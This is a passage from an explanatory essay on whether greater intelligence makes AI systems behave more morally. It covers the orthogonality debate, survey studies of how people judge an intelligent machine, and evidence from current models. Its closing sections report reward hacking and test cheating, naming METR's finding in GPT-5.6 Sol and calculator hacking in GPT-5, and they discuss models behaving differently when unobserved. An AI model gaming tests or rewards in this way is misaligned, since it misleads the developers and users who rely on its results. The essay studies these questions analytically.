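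These problems do not undermine Müller and Cannon's argument, because it rests on a mechanism, the ability to reflect on goals and correct them, rather than on extrapolation from a correlation. If that mechanism works in any sufficiently intelligent mind, it does not matter that no one has measured the conduct of people at +10 SD. Crime statistics also do little to support the argument, because they do not show that intelligent people stay out of prison because of moral reflection.

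Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies that being able to revise a goal is different from having a reason to revise it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any change of goal by how many paperclips result, and a more humane goal would result in fewer. In his summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win, and so has a reason not to start supporting the other side, because that would make his team less likely to win.

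People do change their final goals, which seems to count against this. Dung answers first that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise either. The second answer is that intelligence and goals could be linked in people but independent in AI. If the second answer is right, even perfect data on human behavior would not settle the question.

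Dung's argument is strongest for a machine with a single fixed goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict, and Aaronson expects that AI systems may have partial or changeable goals. A machine that wanted both paperclips and human approval would have a reason to think about which mattered more. It might then give up the approval as easily as the paperclips. Reflection would make its goals more consistent, but would improve them only if some were good to begin with.

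Another argument, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, is meant to supply the missing motive. If there are moral facts that a mind can discover, a superintelligence would discover them. If sincerely judging an act to be right also always brings some motivation to do it, the machine would be motivated to act well. In a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks believers in moral facts are more likely than others to reject the second view.

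Dung argues that even if both views are true, they don't make anyone safer. Philosophers who accept the link between judgement and motivation don't deny that someone could give excellent moral advice and feel no pull to follow it. They say that such a person is not making sincere moral judgements. So their view also allows for a superintelligence that calls killing wrong, without meaning it, while killing everyone.

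The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a closer connection, which Dung also discusses. Learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, so a system could not easily learn one without the other. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but the meta-analysis of the dark triad found almost no link between psychopathy and general intelligence, which makes that evidence less convincing.

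Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. They can train it to pursue almost any reward skilfully, including a pointless one. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. This supports the independence of skill and goals in narrow tasks. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world problems from an equally arbitrary reward.

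The orthogonality thesis is also easy to overuse. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that its defenders prove that an intelligent machine with bad goals is possible, then write as if they had shown it to be likely. Dung's argument, which he describes as mainly a rebuttal of objections, mostly establishes the possibility. That is enough to show that good conduct doesn't follow automatically from intelligence, but how often the two would go together in machines depends on how developers build them.

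### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people infer good character from intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In several, participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous he or it would be.

In one study, 362 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence was very low until a breakthrough made it superhuman. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected higher intelligence to bring a stronger desire to help others, avoid harm and be fair. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of this moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.7 for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral competence, such as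 knowing moral rules and explaining decisions, rose by about 2.4 points for both.

So people make a stronger inference for the machine, although the evidence that intelligence and good conduct go together comes from humans. The starting point may exaggerate the difference, because people may think that a very unintelligent machine has no motives at all, whereas even a very unintelligent man can be kind.

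Participants trusted the improved OmegaAI more but rated it only slightly less dangerous. Participants in a later study, who were asked directly what the breakthrough would change, expected it to make both Tom and OmegaAI more trustworthy but also more dangerous. They were all reacting to a few paragraphs about an imaginary machine, so their answers may not predict how far people would trust a real one.

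### Do more capable models behave better?

Existing AI models provide more direct evidence than people do, and some of it supports the participants. Myers and Everett cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which the more capable models in public use agreed more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to safety training, in which developers reward acceptable answers and search for ways to make the model misbehave. They say a capable model without this training, or with it removed, does not show the same agreement.

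If they are right, the correlation has a shared cause. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also afford the most safety work, and newer models tend to get more of both. The correlation could then break down if competition led a company to cut back on safety work. Agreement with moral intuitions also mostly tests what a model knows about morality, which even Dung expects to improve with intelligence.

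Research on rare harmful answers also suggests that training matters more than size. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B behaved much better than the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which fits the hopeful view. But Olmo-3-7B, slightly smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, behaved much better still. Size is only a rough guide to capability, so this comparison does not rule out an effect of intelligence.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that as systems improve, they become less likely to learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. In a well-known example, a simple game-playing agent learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. According to the paper, any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and more capable systems have less room for such errors because they meet a wider range of situations. This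 is plausible for goals that a system has misunderstood. It is less reassuring about a system that understands the intended goal but pursues another, because explaining the mistake shows only that the system knows what its developers wanted.

The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol and the calculator hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5 series give some reason to worry about this. Greater ability gives a model more ways to misbehave, which matters to anyone who has to rely on it, even though a less capable model might have cheated just as much if it had known how.

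A model can become better at judging what people consider right and also find more ways to cheat when a test rewards cheating, so these findings are consistent with the better scores on moral questions. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give models of different capability the same safety training and measure how they behave when cheating appears likely to go unnoticed. This experiment could show a trend among existing models, but extending that trend to a superintelligence would still require a reason to think the same training would keep working.
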